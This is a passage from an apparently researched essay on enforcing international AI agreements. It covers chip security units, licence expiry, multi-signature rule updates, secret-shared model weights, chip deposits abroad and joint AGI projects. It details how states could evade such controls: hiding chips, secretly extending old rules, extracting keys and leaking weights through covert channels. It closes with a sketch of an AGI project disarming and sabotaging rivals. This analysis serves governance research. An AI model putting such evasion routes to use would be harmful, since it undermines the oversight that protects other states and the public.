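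Verification also needs somebody to act on what the chips report. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) examined 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties. Inspectors from international institutions used remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states sent to check on each other. The paper recommends continuous monitoring of compute, with on-site inspections as a backstop. It also notes that states have not used their right to demand a special inspection when a great power backed the violator, so it proposes that unusual patterns of compute use trigger one automatically. That would help a small country more than it would help B, which is a great power and would hardly hesitate to accuse A.

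### Chips outside the system

None of this controls chips that lack the unit. Suppose that from some date every new AI chip had one. Petrie and Aarne use an estimate from Epoch AI, a research institute, that the computing power of Nvidia's installed chips doubles every ten months. If this continued and nobody scrapped any chips, the older ones would provide half the total computing power after ten months and an eighth after two and a half years. They could still do as much computing as before, though, and better algorithms would make them more useful over time.

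Aarne and Petrie would take a census of these chips from manufacturers' records, inspect them, and recall some to add the unit. They expect to find most of the chips fairly easily, because a few multinational companies hold the vast majority in a limited number of large data centres. But they acknowledge that the census could miss some, particularly if a government made companies falsify their records. They would probably exempt gaming chips. The best of these are not dramatically weaker than data centre chips, but there may be too few to matter, and anyone trying to buy a large share would stand out.

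Someone would also have to monitor the factories that make the security units. Andersson Sundén and colleagues recount that thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked every truck that left, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. Aarne and Petrie would similarly place staff from each major bloc in the security-unit factories and test a random sample of the finished devices. Testing one device in a thousand would give inspectors a 63% chance of picking at least one from a sabotaged batch of 1,000, but only about a 10% chance with a batch of 100.

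A could also claim that, for example, 5,000 chips had disappeared in shipping when they were really in a secret data centre. B could not easily disprove this, because some chips do go missing. Under a ruleset, the missing chips would still enforce the rules, but under verification nothing would restrict them. Aarne and Petrie call this the missing chips problem.

One solution is to make every chip stop working unless it regularly receives a new licence. If licences lasted three months, the parties could refuse to renew those of the missing chips, which would shut down within that time. Petrie and colleagues explain that the licences have to expire because an owner controls what reaches a chip and could block a signal telling it to stop.

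Location checks could reveal a missing chip sooner. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within ten milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. Most such checks can only locate a chip to roughly the right country, so B might learn that a chip had left A's territory but not that A had moved it from a declared data centre to a secret one nearby. Detecting that move would take a server very close to the declared site. If A managed to extract the chip's secret key, another machine could answer in its place.

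### How close the technology is

In April 2025, flexHEG consisted of designs and an early prototype that measured a chip's power use. Commercial products did some of what flexHEG was meant to do. Nvidia offered an early version of "confidential computing", which encrypts data and lets a machine attest to the software it has loaded. It worked within a single server but not yet across the many servers that a large training run needs, and Nvidia did not claim that it could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. It also relied on secure areas inside ordinary processors, where researchers sometimes find serious flaws that an attacker could exploit without opening the machine. Mithril Security and EQTY Lab were using similar technology to create signed records of how a model was trained.

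Stronger enclosures existed for small security devices. Four products from IBM and Private Machines had the highest rating under FIPS 140, the standard used to certify such protection, and Petrie and Aarne knew of no public break of any of them. But someone had broken an older IBM device, and some of the seals that inspectors used during the Cold War reportedly failed. Engineers would also have to adapt these enclosures to AI chips, which can give off 1,200 watts of heat that must escape through the walls.

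Petrie and Aarne wanted the units to be ready by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. They thought deployment could take two to four years if engineers could easily add the units to existing hardware or adapt components already in it. Otherwise, manufacturers might need one to four years to change their designs, and the new chips would take another 2.7 to 3.9 years to displace the old ones in leading AI work. A project starting in October 2026 would finish between late 2028 and late 2030 by the easier route, or between mid-2030 and late 2034 by the harder one.

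Counting operations is also one of the simpler checks. To show that A had trained an agent to follow the treaty, the chips would need a verified record of the run's calculations and a way to interpret it. For 100,000 chips, that record could grow by a gigabyte every second. Petrie and Aarne think this needs significant research and recommend making it the focus of a major project.

They and their colleagues hoped that commercial demand and American export controls would pay for much of the early development. In January 2025 the United States announced rules requiring companies that ran leading American models in many foreign countries to protect the weights even from employees with physical access, but the Commerce Department said in May 2025 that it would rescind them. The 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén and colleagues relies on sources that need no new chips, such as power-grid data,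 export records and voluntary company reports. They warn that inspection rules would need constant revision because AI changes every 6 to 24 months, whereas the procedures of the 1997 Chemical Weapons Convention have largely lasted.

### Who controls the chips

Security units can keep up with these changes only if someone can update them. The owner might prefer the old rules, so a ruleset would need the same expiry used to catch missing chips. A device that had not installed the latest update would lock. Whoever approved the updates and licences could then shut down a data centre by withholding approval. A government with sole control over approvals could disable a rival's chips, or those of a domestic company or university that had displeased it.

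Aarne and Petrie think this is less of a danger with verification, because the units would give governments no new means of coercion. Owners would always know what they were proving and could decline. (This would be little protection in a state that punished anyone who declined.) Aarne and Petrie would also limit any enforcement to specialised AI chips, excluding personal devices.

One proposal for rulesets is a baseline set of permissions that nobody could revoke, somewhat like a bill of rights. A device whose rules had expired would still run any computation in a cluster too small to be dangerous, along with particular models that the authorities had already approved as safe. However, nobody could force an owner to repair a flaw in the baseline, or to accept a stricter one if better algorithms later made small clusters dangerous.

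David Dalrymple, who came up with flexHEG, wanted a version in which the chips would enforce their rules entirely by themselves, without reporting to any authority or anyone even knowing who owned them. The rules would also limit what later rules could contain. Petrie and colleagues, who include Dalrymple, think this is probably not feasible, at least at first. Engineers would have to define something like a "backdoor" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, in software that nobody could ever correct. Even then, the people with the power to write the rules might choose not to limit themselves. The more practical protection is to divide that power, for example by letting any one of several states issue licences, so that a chip would stop only if all of them refused.

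## Changes that need several parties' signatures

Rules on a chip bind A only if A cannot rewrite them alone. The usual way to arrange this is multi-key authorisation, in which several parties each hold a key and an action goes ahead only when enough of them have used theirs.

### Locks on nuclear weapons

The closest precedent is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the correct code. In the early 1960s the United States kept many nuclear weapons with allied forces in Europe. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962) records President Kennedy's decision to buy locks for every nuclear weapon assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied troops held it. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy had stopped sending nuclear weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way.

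Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, listed four things a lock might do, in order of difficulty. It might stop a deranged individual, meet the legal requirement for American control, stop troops from firing without authority in a crisis, or make the weapon useless to a group or foreign power that seized it. Wiesner thought the last would require weapons that destroyed themselves if anyone tried to bypass the lock.

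The locks bound American soldiers and the allies who hosted the weapons, but not the United States, which held the codes. Some early versions split the combination between two people, but both answered to the same president. Wiesner pointed out that the government could always give the combination to the officer guarding the weapon, which would restore the old arrangement. American missile silos reportedly used a code of eight zeros for years. A and B would need a lock that its owner could not open alone.

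They would also have to worry that an owner with enough time could break the lock. After the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had the warheads and Moscow had the codes. Time magazine reported that senior Russian officers expected Ukraine to break the codes in six months to a year. *Budapest Memorandum at 25* (2020), from Harvard's Belfer Center, says Ukraine could have developed the missing elements of a nuclear weapons programme fairly quickly. Clara Guest's *Would Russia have invaded Ukraine if Soviet nuclear weapons had remained* (2022) notes that many experts doubt that Ukraine could have gained independent control, and adds that it had no facilities for maintaining warheads. A would have far more money and skill than Ukraine did, so B could not count on its key to do more than delay A unless tampering also destroyed the chip.

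### How the chips would count signatures

A phone accepts a software update only if the phone's maker has signed it. Petrie and Aarne would extend this to several signers. The guarantee processor on each chip would store a list of public keys and a number, k, and would install an update only once it had valid signatures from k different signers on the list.

Replacing all the software might require signatures from a large majority of the parties, while adjusting a limit within an agreed range might require a smaller majority. Petrie and Aarne also recommend signatures that a quantum computer could not forge, because advances in AI might bring such computers sooner. If A learned to forge B's signature, the signature requirement would no longer protect B.

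Aarne and Petrie describe a simple version for an international agreement. A small set of approvers, which are major states or blocs, put their public keys into the devices during assembly. The arrangement then has three rules:

- Every approver must sign a change to the ruleset.
- Each version expires after a set time, for example three months, and a chip locks if its owner has not installed a valid version by then.
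- If the approvers can't agree on a new version, a majority of them can extend the current one.

Suppose A, B and a third bloc, C, sign a version on 1 January that expires on 31 March. In March they negotiate a stricter cap on training. If all three sign, owners install the new version and the cap takes effect. If B refuses, A and C can extend the old version to 30 June. If only A wants the extension, every chip locks on 31 March.

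Unanimity makes it hard for one group to use the rules for its own political ends, but it also lets the approver least worried about a danger decide whether a rule against it passes. A longer list of approvers is likely to include someone even less worried. More approvers also take longer to agree, which is a problem when AI is changing quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that smaller states could share one key and act as a single approver.

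### Why the rules expire

An owner can ignore a new rule only until the current period expires. With a three-month period, the cluster in the earlier example, which reaches 10^26 operations in just under twelve days, could finish seven such runs before a stricter cap applied to it. Aarne and Petrie would start with periods of perhaps one month, while engineers were still finding faults in the software, and lengthen them later. Very frequent renewals would burden operators, particularly those who keep their chips off the internet for security. Aarne and Petrie suggest that these operators could receive renewals through a one-way link that lets nothing out.

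The chip also has to measure how much time has passed. If it counted its working cycles instead of using a clock, an owner could leave it idle and save up permitted time for later. Regular usage reports might expose this.

The parties could instead drop the forced updates, ask owners to prove which version they are running, and retaliate against anyone who falls behind. But A could quietly delay an update until B had installed it, and would then be the only one still able to do what the new rule forbade. Another option is a ratchet, which allows rules to change only by becoming more permissive. Owners would install such updates willingly, and nobody would have to fear an abusive new rule. The original rules would need to be very strict, though, since nobody could tighten them after discovering a new danger or a flaw in the software.

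### When some votes are enough

The parties could also decide by voting. In a k-of-n arrangement, any k of the n votes can pass a change. Larger states could hold more votes than smaller ones, and Aarne and Petrie think even some multinational companies might have enough influence to negotiate a vote.

If a change needs seven of ten votes, four votes can block it, because only six are left. In general, if a change needs k of n votes, blocking it takes n − k + 1. Aarne and Petrie give the number as n − k, which is one too few. A state that relied on their formula would accept three votes out of ten, believing it had a veto, although the other seven votes could pass a change without it.

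The difference also affects who else gets a say. If A, B and C each wanted a veto under the seven-vote rule, they would need four votes each, or twelve in total, and there are only ten. Raising the requirement to eight would let each bloc block a change with three votes, leaving one vote for everyone else. That last vote would never decide anything, because the three blocs could pass whatever they agreed on with nine votes, and if one of them refused, the remaining seven would fall short. The arrangement would therefore have the same effect as the approver scheme.

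Aarne and Petrie expect major states to insist on something like a veto, because without one the others could gang up on them. Seven signers could vote to slow down the one type of chip that B uses, or to force B to share its technology. They could also remove B from the list of signers, since Aarne and Petrie would allow an update to change that list. Under the unanimous scheme, removing B would require B's signature.

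A ban on rules that favour or harm particular states would help, but nobody knows how to define it precisely enough for a chip to apply. States might still accept majority voting if each were unsure whether it would be the one outvoted, and saw some value in letting a majority restrain a state that had grown too powerful. This resembles the insurance argument for signing the 70/30 deal early, and both arguments would weaken as it became clear which state was leading.

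### Refusing to renew, and renewing in secret

Expiry lets every approver threaten to withhold renewal. If A and B are the only approvers and both must sign any renewal, B could refuse to sign before the 31 March expiry unless A dropped a tariff that has nothing to do with AI. Without a renewal, both parties' chips would lock, but A would probably give in if its economy relied on chips much more heavily than B's.

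Letting fewer approvers extend the current version would weaken a hold-out's position, because the chips would keep running during the dispute. It would also favour whoever preferred the existing rules, since an approver that opposed a tighter cap could refuse every new version and rely on repeated extensions. That would also leave unfixed any software flaws the new versions addressed. The baseline of permissions that nobody can revoke would also make a lock-down less severe, but Aarne and Petrie think it would be very hard to build into early devices, and they doubt that major states would accept being shut out of leading AI research indefinitely.

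Easy extensions also allow a different kind of cheating. Suppose A, B and C learn of a new danger and all sign a stricter version. If one signature is enough for an extension, A can also secretly extend the old version and keep using it in a few data centres. The chips there would hold a valid signature and no evidence that a stricter version existed.

Requiring more signatures for an extension would make this harder, since A would need accomplices, but it would also make it easier for a few approvers to block every extension. The table shows the trade-off.

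| Approvers | Signatures needed to extend | Fewest who can secretly extend the old rules | Fewest who can block an extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to one more than the number of approvers, so no threshold improves both. With three approvers, a majority rule puts both numbers at two, so A and C could refuse to extend until B met their demands. If one signature were enough, B could protect itself by extending alone, but a party that wanted to cheat could do the same. With only two approvers, A and B would have to choose between a system that either of them could freeze and one that either could secretly prolong.

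Two other remedies for the secret extension are chips that prove which version they are running and chips that block a return to an older one. These would detect the extension in A's data centres if B could see them all, but A could hide some chips and say they had gone missing in shipping.

The other remedy is to make double signing impossible. Each approver would keep its secret key in its own guarantee processor, which would number everything it signed and refuse to sign two versions for overlapping periods. Aarne and Petrie leave the details to further research. The processor restrains an approver only if no copy of the key exists elsewhere. Petrie and Aarne also write that anyone can prove A signed an update by producing the signature, but proving that A did not sign one would probably take evidence from every device that holds A's key.

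### When one approver has freed its own chips

The most dangerous hold-out is a party that no longer needs the renewal. If A secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips, it could stop signing and wait for the current version to expire. B's chips would then lock while A's kept running. Under the simple scheme this would take at most three months, and A would not need to attack anything.

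If B could extend the current version alone, its chips would keep working, which would prevent the sudden shutdown. B would still suffer the slower loss, because only B would be bound by the old limits and it could not lift them without A's signature.

The parties could instead have chips default to unrestricted use when a version expired, as in the binding commitments that Petrie and colleagues describe. A would then gain nothing by withholding its signature, since B's chips would be unrestricted within three months. But any approver could end the agreement by withholding its signature, so the ruleset would lose its main advantage over verification. It would still give B three months' notice, which might be enough if A's lead were small.

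### Withholding renewal until A pays

The power to freeze the system is a defect if the aim is to keep everyone's chips running, but a bloc that was falling behind might want it very much. Aarne and Petrie discuss a mutual veto, in which each bloc could disable much of the other's AI compute by withholding a licence. The veto is meant to give the trailing side a way to make the leader slow down or share its technology, though they don't expect either side to use it regularly. They call it less explosive than "mutual assured AI malfunction", a proposal by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues in which states deter one another from a bid for dominance by threatening to sabotage the AI projects involved.

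Under the 70/30 deal, B would sign A's renewal each quarter after receiving its share. If a delivery did not arrive, B would withhold its signature and A's chips would lock at the end of the quarter. A could then deliver what it owed or go without the chips.

Whether A pays depends on g, the fraction of its 10,000 units of income that needs those chips. A is certain to lose that income if it defaults, so it prefers to pay only if g exceeds 30%, as with any fixed penalty. If g were half, defaulting would leave A with 5,000 units, compared with 7,000 for paying. If g were a fifth, defaulting would leave A with 8,000, and B's threat would fail.

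This kind of penalty avoids a problem that Patell and Guest raise, which is that stakes set aside before AGI may look trivial to a leader that has since become vastly richer. The chips become more valuable as A's economy comes to depend on them, so the threat grows as A gets richer.

Timing would still slightly favour A, which could miss a delivery the day after B renewed the licence and have nearly three months of computing left. With 3,000 units spread evenly over ten years, each quarterly delivery is 75 units, more than seven times what B owns today. B could insist on receiving each delivery before renewing, or on shorter licences.

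A has reason to fear the veto even if it intends to keep the agreement. If half of A's income depends on the chips, A would rather hand over 45% than see them lock, so B could demand more than its 30% by threatening to lock them. A could threaten B's chips in return, but B has the smaller economy and would have less to lose. A might therefore refuse to grant the veto, or grant it only if B accepted a smaller share. The parties could perhaps put B's key in a device that signed automatically whenever the agreed power arrived. Both sides would have to trust the device's meter, and the size of B's 30% would still be calculated from A's accounts.

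A veto over all of A's chips would also shut down any hospitals and power grids that relied on them, so B might hesitate to use it, and A might doubt that B would. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the veto to chips used for AI research and leaving chips that run finished models under a permanent baseline. Petrie and colleagues mention a similar idea, in which the devices would require several states' approval for large new training runs. Either limit would make the threat more believable but weaker, because the veto would slow A's progress without affecting the models already running the solar collectors. As a result, g might fall below 30%.

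A could also reduce g by making chips without the unit. Suppose that A's income is proportional to its compute, that B can lock all of A's chips today, and that every chip A adds is unrestricted. If A's total compute doubled every ten months, the pace Epoch AI estimated for Nvidia's installed chips, the share B could lock would fall below 30% after about 17 months. If B was looking, it would see the new factories well before then, and it would have to use its leverage before that share shrank too far.

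Aarne and Petrie suggest spreading chip production so that no bloc can make advanced chips alone. They noted in 2025 that no state had a complete domestic supply chain for the most advanced chips. If A had to buy an essential part from B, B's veto would last until A learned to make that part itself.

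## Dividing custody of compute and model weights

A veto over chip licences binds A only while A needs chips that B can lock. The blocs could also divide custody of model weights and computing hardware, so that neither could run the strongest AI without something the other held. The longer A would need to replace what B held, the more firmly this would bind A. Copying a file takes minutes, replacing a seized data centre might take months, and building a chip industry would probably take years.

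### Splitting a key so that nobody can use it alone

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method for dividing a secret in 1979. Suppose A, B and a neutral country, C, want any two of them to be able to recover a secret number that none of them can recover alone. The secret is 5, and they do their arithmetic modulo 17, so numbers start again from 0 after 16. A machine picks a random multiplier, here 3, and draws the line 5 + 3x. It gives A the line's value at x = 1 (8), B the value at x = 2 (11) and C the value at x = 3 (14), then erases the line.

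If A and C pool their shares, they see that the line rises by 6 over two steps, or 3 per step, so going back one step from A's 8 gives 5. B and C find the same rise of 3, and going back two steps from B's 11 also gives 5.

A alone learns nothing about the secret, because every number from 0 to 16 remains equally likely. Its share of 8 fits a secret of 5 with a multiplier of 3, a secret of 0 with a multiplier of 8, and a secret of 16 with a multiplier of 9 (because 25 wraps round to 8). Without the wrapping, and with no negative numbers, A would know that the secret was no larger than 8.

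Schemes with higher thresholds use curves instead of lines. *Optimizing Privacy-Preserving Primitives to Support LLM-Scale Applications* (2025) describes the general scheme, in which the secret is the constant term of a polynomial of degree t and any t + 1 shares recover it. A real key would need a far larger modulus than 17. The parties would probably encrypt the weights and split only the short key, because each share is as large as the secret.

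If any two of three shares were enough to open the model, parties A and C could open it without B. Requiring all three shares would prevent that, but any one party could then block the others, and losing a single share would make the model permanently unreadable.

Neither threshold helps if somebody already has a complete copy of the weights. A bloc that trained the model alone would have one, so the blocs would have to hold the weights jointly from the start of training. They would also have to run the model without exposing the weights. On an ordinary computer, the full weights sit in memory once two parties have pooled their shares. Whoever runs that computer can copy them and would then no longer need anyone else's share.

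### Running a model that nobody holds whole

Secure multi-party computation lets parties compute on shares without combining them. Suppose a second secret, 2, lies on the line 2 + x, which gives A, B and C the shares 3, 4 and 5. Each party adds its two shares, so A has 8 + 3 = 11 and B has 11 + 4 = 15. The line through these sums rises by 4 per step, so going back one step from 11 gives 7, the sum of the two secrets, without any of the parties seeing the 5 or the 2.

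Multiplying two secrets is harder because the parties have to exchange messages, and a language model needs vast numbers of multiplications. *From Models to Services* (2026), a survey of security methods for AI services, reports that the first test on a model with 7 billion parameters took about five minutes per token, a word or part of a word. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take nearly 42 hours. Most tests use models about the size of BERT, a much smaller language model from 2018. The five-minute figure also assumes "semi-honest" parties, who follow the procedure and only try to learn from what they see. A bloc trying to escape a treaty might not follow the procedure.

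Progress has been modest compared with the size of the gap. *FuseFSS* (2026) reports a saving of about a quarter over the previous best method of its kind, on a version of BERT. Adding parties also slows the computation. In *Federated Inference* (2026), going from two parties to four roughly doubled the running time of one very small neural network and nearly quadrupled that of another, even with no network delay. Computing on shares might suit small, rare tasks, such as jointly signing new chip rules, but it could not run the agents that manage the solar collectors.

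A faster approach, described in *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage et al., 2026), is to divide the model itself into consecutive stages. Each participant runs one stage and passes the results to the next participant, so nobody has the whole model at any one time. A patient participant could still leave, rejoin under another name and collect the stages one by one.

To prevent this, neighbouring stages keep changing their weights in ways that cancel out. For example, if one stage multiplies its input by 6 and the next by 5, together they multiply by 30. The two stages agree on a random number, say 2. The first multiplies its weight by 2 and the second divides by 2, so the weights become 12 and 2.5, which still multiply to 30. Both stages then erase the 2. If the next random number is 4, the weights become 48 and 0.625. Someone who had collected the original 6 and the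 latest 0.625 would get 3.75 instead of 30, which is useless. Real stages do this with large matrices.

Suppose an attacker controls 0.1% of the machines in a network that runs ten copies of a ten-stage model. Each time the attacker rejoins, it has about a 1% chance of landing on any given stage, so after 500 attempts the chance that it has held all ten is above 90%. If the weights keep changing, the pieces must also come from nearly the same moment. Long and colleagues estimate the chance of success at about (T − 2)(3pR)^S, where p is the attacker's share of the machines, R the number of copies, S the number of stages and T the number of changes so far. Over a million changes, this attacker's chance would be below one in a billion.

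The measured overhead is small. Changing the weights of a one-billion-parameter model every 30 seconds slowed it by about 3% and increased its memory use by 10%. Training took 1.6% longer. After 10,000 changes, the models' output was practically the same. Long and colleagues also tried to train mismatched pieces back into a working model, which took at least 60% of the computing needed to train from scratch.

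These results apply less well to A and B than they first appear to. Long and colleagues simulated their network on a single machine and assumed that most participants were honest and that no attacker had more than a small part of the total compute. A and B would each supply about half of the compute. They could agree that each would always run the same stages, but then changing the weights would protect them very little, since neither would be collecting pieces one after another. A would see all the inputs and outputs of B's stages and could train substitutes to imitate them. Long and colleagues did not test that attack.

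Even if replacing B's stages took 60% of the original training compute, A could do it quickly. The 100,000-chip cluster in the earlier example could do 60% of a 10^26-operation run in a week. Splitting the weights is therefore a weak barrier against a bloc with a lot of compute, though it is a strong one against someone with little.

The changing weights would also hinder B's inspectors. Long and colleagues acknowledge that their method prevents anyone from inspecting or disabling the weights. The short code that would show whether A had altered an approved model would go out of date every 30 seconds.

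The remaining option is the sealed chips described earlier, which could combine two parties' key shares internally and decrypt the weights there. *Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) cites measurements showing that this kind of protection slows Nvidia's Hopper chips by no more than 7%. It also notes that researchers have broken such enclaves by observing their timing and patterns of memory use. If the chips were in A's own buildings, A could study them for as long as it liked, and it would need to break into only one.

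*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar lock for a whole data centre. A gateway uses keys from both parties to encrypt everything that leaves, so neither can read a copied file without the other. But the parties have to decrypt some outputs to use them, and A might hide stolen data in those outputs, for example in the last digits of timestamps. A model with a trillion one-byte parameters contains 8 trillion bits. At a million hidden bits a second, it would leak in about three months, and at a thousand a second, in about 250 years. The parties would therefore have to limit how much the site could send out.

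### Chips held abroad as a deposit

B could also hold A to its word through A's AI chips. Patell and Guest suggest that a state could house a significant number of its chips in a jurisdiction over which it has little control, and use them remotely to train and run models. If the state broke its commitment, the host could seize or destroy the chips. This is a reducible cost, because the owner keeps the benefit of the chips as long as it keeps its word. In the example, C would host A's chips. Patell and Guest see three difficulties with any such deposit.

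If A deposited money and got it back on a fixed date, it could break the agreement the next day. Chips largely avoid this problem because A can keep using them while they stay abroad indefinitely. Alternatively, C could return the deposit a set time after A reached some threshold in AI development, which would give B a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up. That might be enough to prevent a war, but the 70/30 deal needs an indefinite deposit because a promise to share the output of solar collectors has to last as long as the collectors do.

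A small deposit would not deter A, and a large one might be politically impossible. AI-driven growth could make a deposit trivial, so Patell and Guest suggest increasing it as the economy grows, or depositing things that AI would not make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. Harack and colleagues suggest that states could move compute to neutral territory gradually and in lockstep, so that each step reassures the others.

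The table shows how quickly a fixed deposit of chips would lose its effect, again assuming that A's total compute doubles every ten months. The middle column assumes that A keeps every new chip at home. The last column assumes that C seizes the deposit immediately and that A's factories keep operating as before.

| Share of A's chips held abroad | Months until the share falls below 30% | Months for A to make up a seizure |
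|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4 | 5 |
| 50% | 7 | 6 |
| 70% | 12 | 8 |

If A's income depended entirely on compute, 30% would be the smallest loss that deterred it, but only if the loss were permanent. A seizure would take A's chips but not its factories, so A could replace them. Suppose the collectors and everything else bring in 1,000 units a year, of which B is owed 300. If C seized 70% of A's chips and A replaced them steadily over eight months, A would lose roughly 230 units. It would recover that within ten months by keeping B's share and would continue to profit every year, so losing the deposit would act only as a one-time fine.

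A seizure would hurt A much more if it also stopped A from replacing the chips, perhaps because A's factories depended on parts from C. It would also matter more if the race were close. A setback of five or six months could erase A's lead if B were three months behind, but not if B were three years behind.

If A is strong enough to overpower B, it might recover its chips by force. Patell and Guest answer that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed a breach, so A would have to attack B and C at the same time, which is harder than attacking B alone. Harack and colleagues consider a site that both parties control jointly, where nothing enters or leaves unless both agree, and each might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device that could hold data. That right protects secrets, and it would also let B carry out the forfeit itself.

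But it would also let B and C hurt A without cause. The host state can always take the site by force, and Harack and colleagues think any scheme has to assume it might. They propose several sites in different countries, so that no single host could extract concessions by threatening a shutdown. They doubt that a small centre used only for verification would give its host much power. But a site holding 40% of a great power's AI chips could, and it might also make C a target for both blocs.

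A would also be running its most valuable models in another country. According to Harack and colleagues, nobody is known to be able to robustly defend a civilian AI data centre against a serious attack by a state with strong hacking abilities, though they think construction of a neutral centre could plausibly start immediately. If A's weights leaked from such a centre, B would gain a copy, which might help B more than anything else about the deposit. A would consider that risk before agreeing.

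### A model that A cannot take back

A deposit punishes a breach after it happens. A could instead give B part of its share in advance by putting a leading model on the sealed devices described earlier, so that B could use the model privately but not copy it. Aarne and Petrie think states would more likely enforce this sharing by ordinary political means than through the chips, and that A could even charge a market price.

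The question is then how quickly B could replace the newer models that A might stop sending. If A delivered a new model every six months, B would be up to six months behind when a breach occurred. The gap would then grow by a month every month unless B could make progress by itself. B could not retrain the shared model, but could use it to help design its own if the agreed safeguards allowed AI research. B should therefore care a lot about whether they do. A would probably resist allowing it, since the model would then help its closest rival catch up.

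Equal access to a model would not give A and B equal power either, because if A had four times as many chips as B, it could run four times as many copies.

The main risk for A is that B could break into a device, extract the weights and then remove the safeguards. Harack and colleagues think agreements to transfer AI knowledge or resources depend mostly on whether the sender can tolerate the risk of misuse. They expect better verification to help only a little in the next few years.

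Aarne and Petrie doubted that, without a trusted third party to hold models in escrow, chips could make A share each new model before using it. Secret sharing might do part of the third party's job. Before using a new model, A could place an encrypted copy on B's devices and split the key between A, B and C so that any two of them could open it. If A stopped delivering B's power, B and C could then open the copy without A's consent. C would have to refuse if B asked before a breach, and cooperate after a real one. The devices would also have to prove that the encrypted file contained the model A was using, not an older one.

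Even then, B would have only the last model that A deposited. The arrangement would delay when A could safely ignore B, and the length of the delay would depend on how fast models are improving when A defects. During an intelligence explosion, the delay could be quite short.

### One project with shared custody

At the extreme, the blocs would build the strongest models only in a single joint project. Aarne and Petrie point out that the project would not need security units to reconcile secrecy with checking, because the partners would be doing the work together. The units could still help to show that nobody was running a rival project outside. They call a joint project a significant political ask, but think something close to it could grow out of model sharing or mutual vetoes.

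Pooling is also easier to check than most of the alternatives. Harack and colleagues judge that states could verify agreements to pool AI resources today, because joint institutions normally give members enough information to see how the resources are used. They think it would take about five years of serious effort to make rules on what data centres may compute verifiable. As an example of pooling that touched core national interests, they cite the European Coal and Steel Community, which placed French and West German coal and steel under a common authority after the Second World War.

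Forethought has published a fairly detailed design for a joint AGI project, modelled on Intelsat, the international project that developed the first global satellite communications network. In *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), Forethought prefers Intelsat as a model to the Manhattan Project or the physics laboratory CERN, because AGI is a general-purpose technology that people will probably use mainly for commerce. Forethought's best guess, in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, is that the project should admit the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with the countries essential to making advanced chips, such as the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea.

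Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* proposes a project in which the United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. A major decision would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, so the United States would need about 15 more percentage points from other members. Companies would develop the models under contract. Half of the data centres would be in the United States and half in other member countries, with kill switches that the leaders of every founding member would have access to. Each founding member would hold an encrypted part of the model weights.

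If the United States left such a project, it would keep the half of the chips on its own soil, provided it could disable the kill switches there before anyone used them. Dividing the weights would probably not delay it for long. If the project's chips matched the earlier cluster, half of them could repeat a training run of 10^26 operations in about 23 days, and the American contractors would already know how to carry out the run. Making up for the lost chips would take about six months on the table's assumptions.

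The table assumes that the factories keep operating as before, but under this design they might not. The design would cut off any country not in good standing from all AI-related trade, and its members would include countries whose equipment American chipmakers depend on. Control of the supply chain would therefore bind the United States far more firmly than the encrypted weights would. It would probably bind the other members even more tightly, since most of them have no leading AI companies to rely on instead.

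Forethought describes the design's core idea as giving the other members real influence over a relatively small number of decisions while the United States runs the project day to day. Sharing so little power makes the design easier for Washington to accept. The design also excludes China, so the state most likely to be in B's position gets no custody.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) warns that if progress were fast enough, the first project to build AGI might become a world government in practice. An excluded country could threaten war or withhold components needed to make chips to force the project to share its weights, but this pressure would be weaker against a coalition that already contained the whole supply chain. A country without such leverage might steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety or attack the project. Forethought therefore recommends giving outsiders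 major benefits and credible reassurance that the project will respect their sovereignty, but the coalition would then face the same commitment problem as A.

If A and B founded a project together, B would be a member rather than an outsider. Forethought suggests fixing each member's voting power in advance, since otherwise a country could gain control after AGI by rapidly increasing its population, including its digital citizens. A and B could fix their shares at 70% and 30% and require both to agree on important decisions. They would still have to make sure that neither could produce advanced chips alone. Otherwise, either could leave with its half of the project and rebuild the rest.

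Forethought would also make the arrangement explicitly temporary, as Intelsat's was, with members bound to renegotiate after a set number of years. That is sensible for countries that do not know what a good permanent settlement would look like. But it is particularly risky for B, because the renegotiation might come just after A had found a way to do without B.

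## Whether one party could gain a decisive lead

B's safety under any of these arrangements depends on how far ahead AI could put A. Researchers have described three ways to gain a decisive lead: AI that improves AI, an economy that outgrows all others, and weapons that leave a rival unable to retaliate.

### AI that speeds up AI research

AI companies already rely on AI agents for much of their engineering. If agents took over research as well, each better model would help build the next one sooner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes similar loops for hardware, in which AI helps design better chips and make more of them. Better algorithms need no new factories, so a single project could greatly improve its models using the computers it already had.

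Forethought warns that the first AGI project might become a world government. The warning assumes that this process goes far enough and that nobody quickly checks it. The project might then automate almost the whole economy, raise an army very quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and sabotage anyone trying to catch up. Forethought calls this scenario speculative. Whether it could happen depends on how fast progress becomes, how long it lasts and how much of it the project can achieve without outside suppliers.

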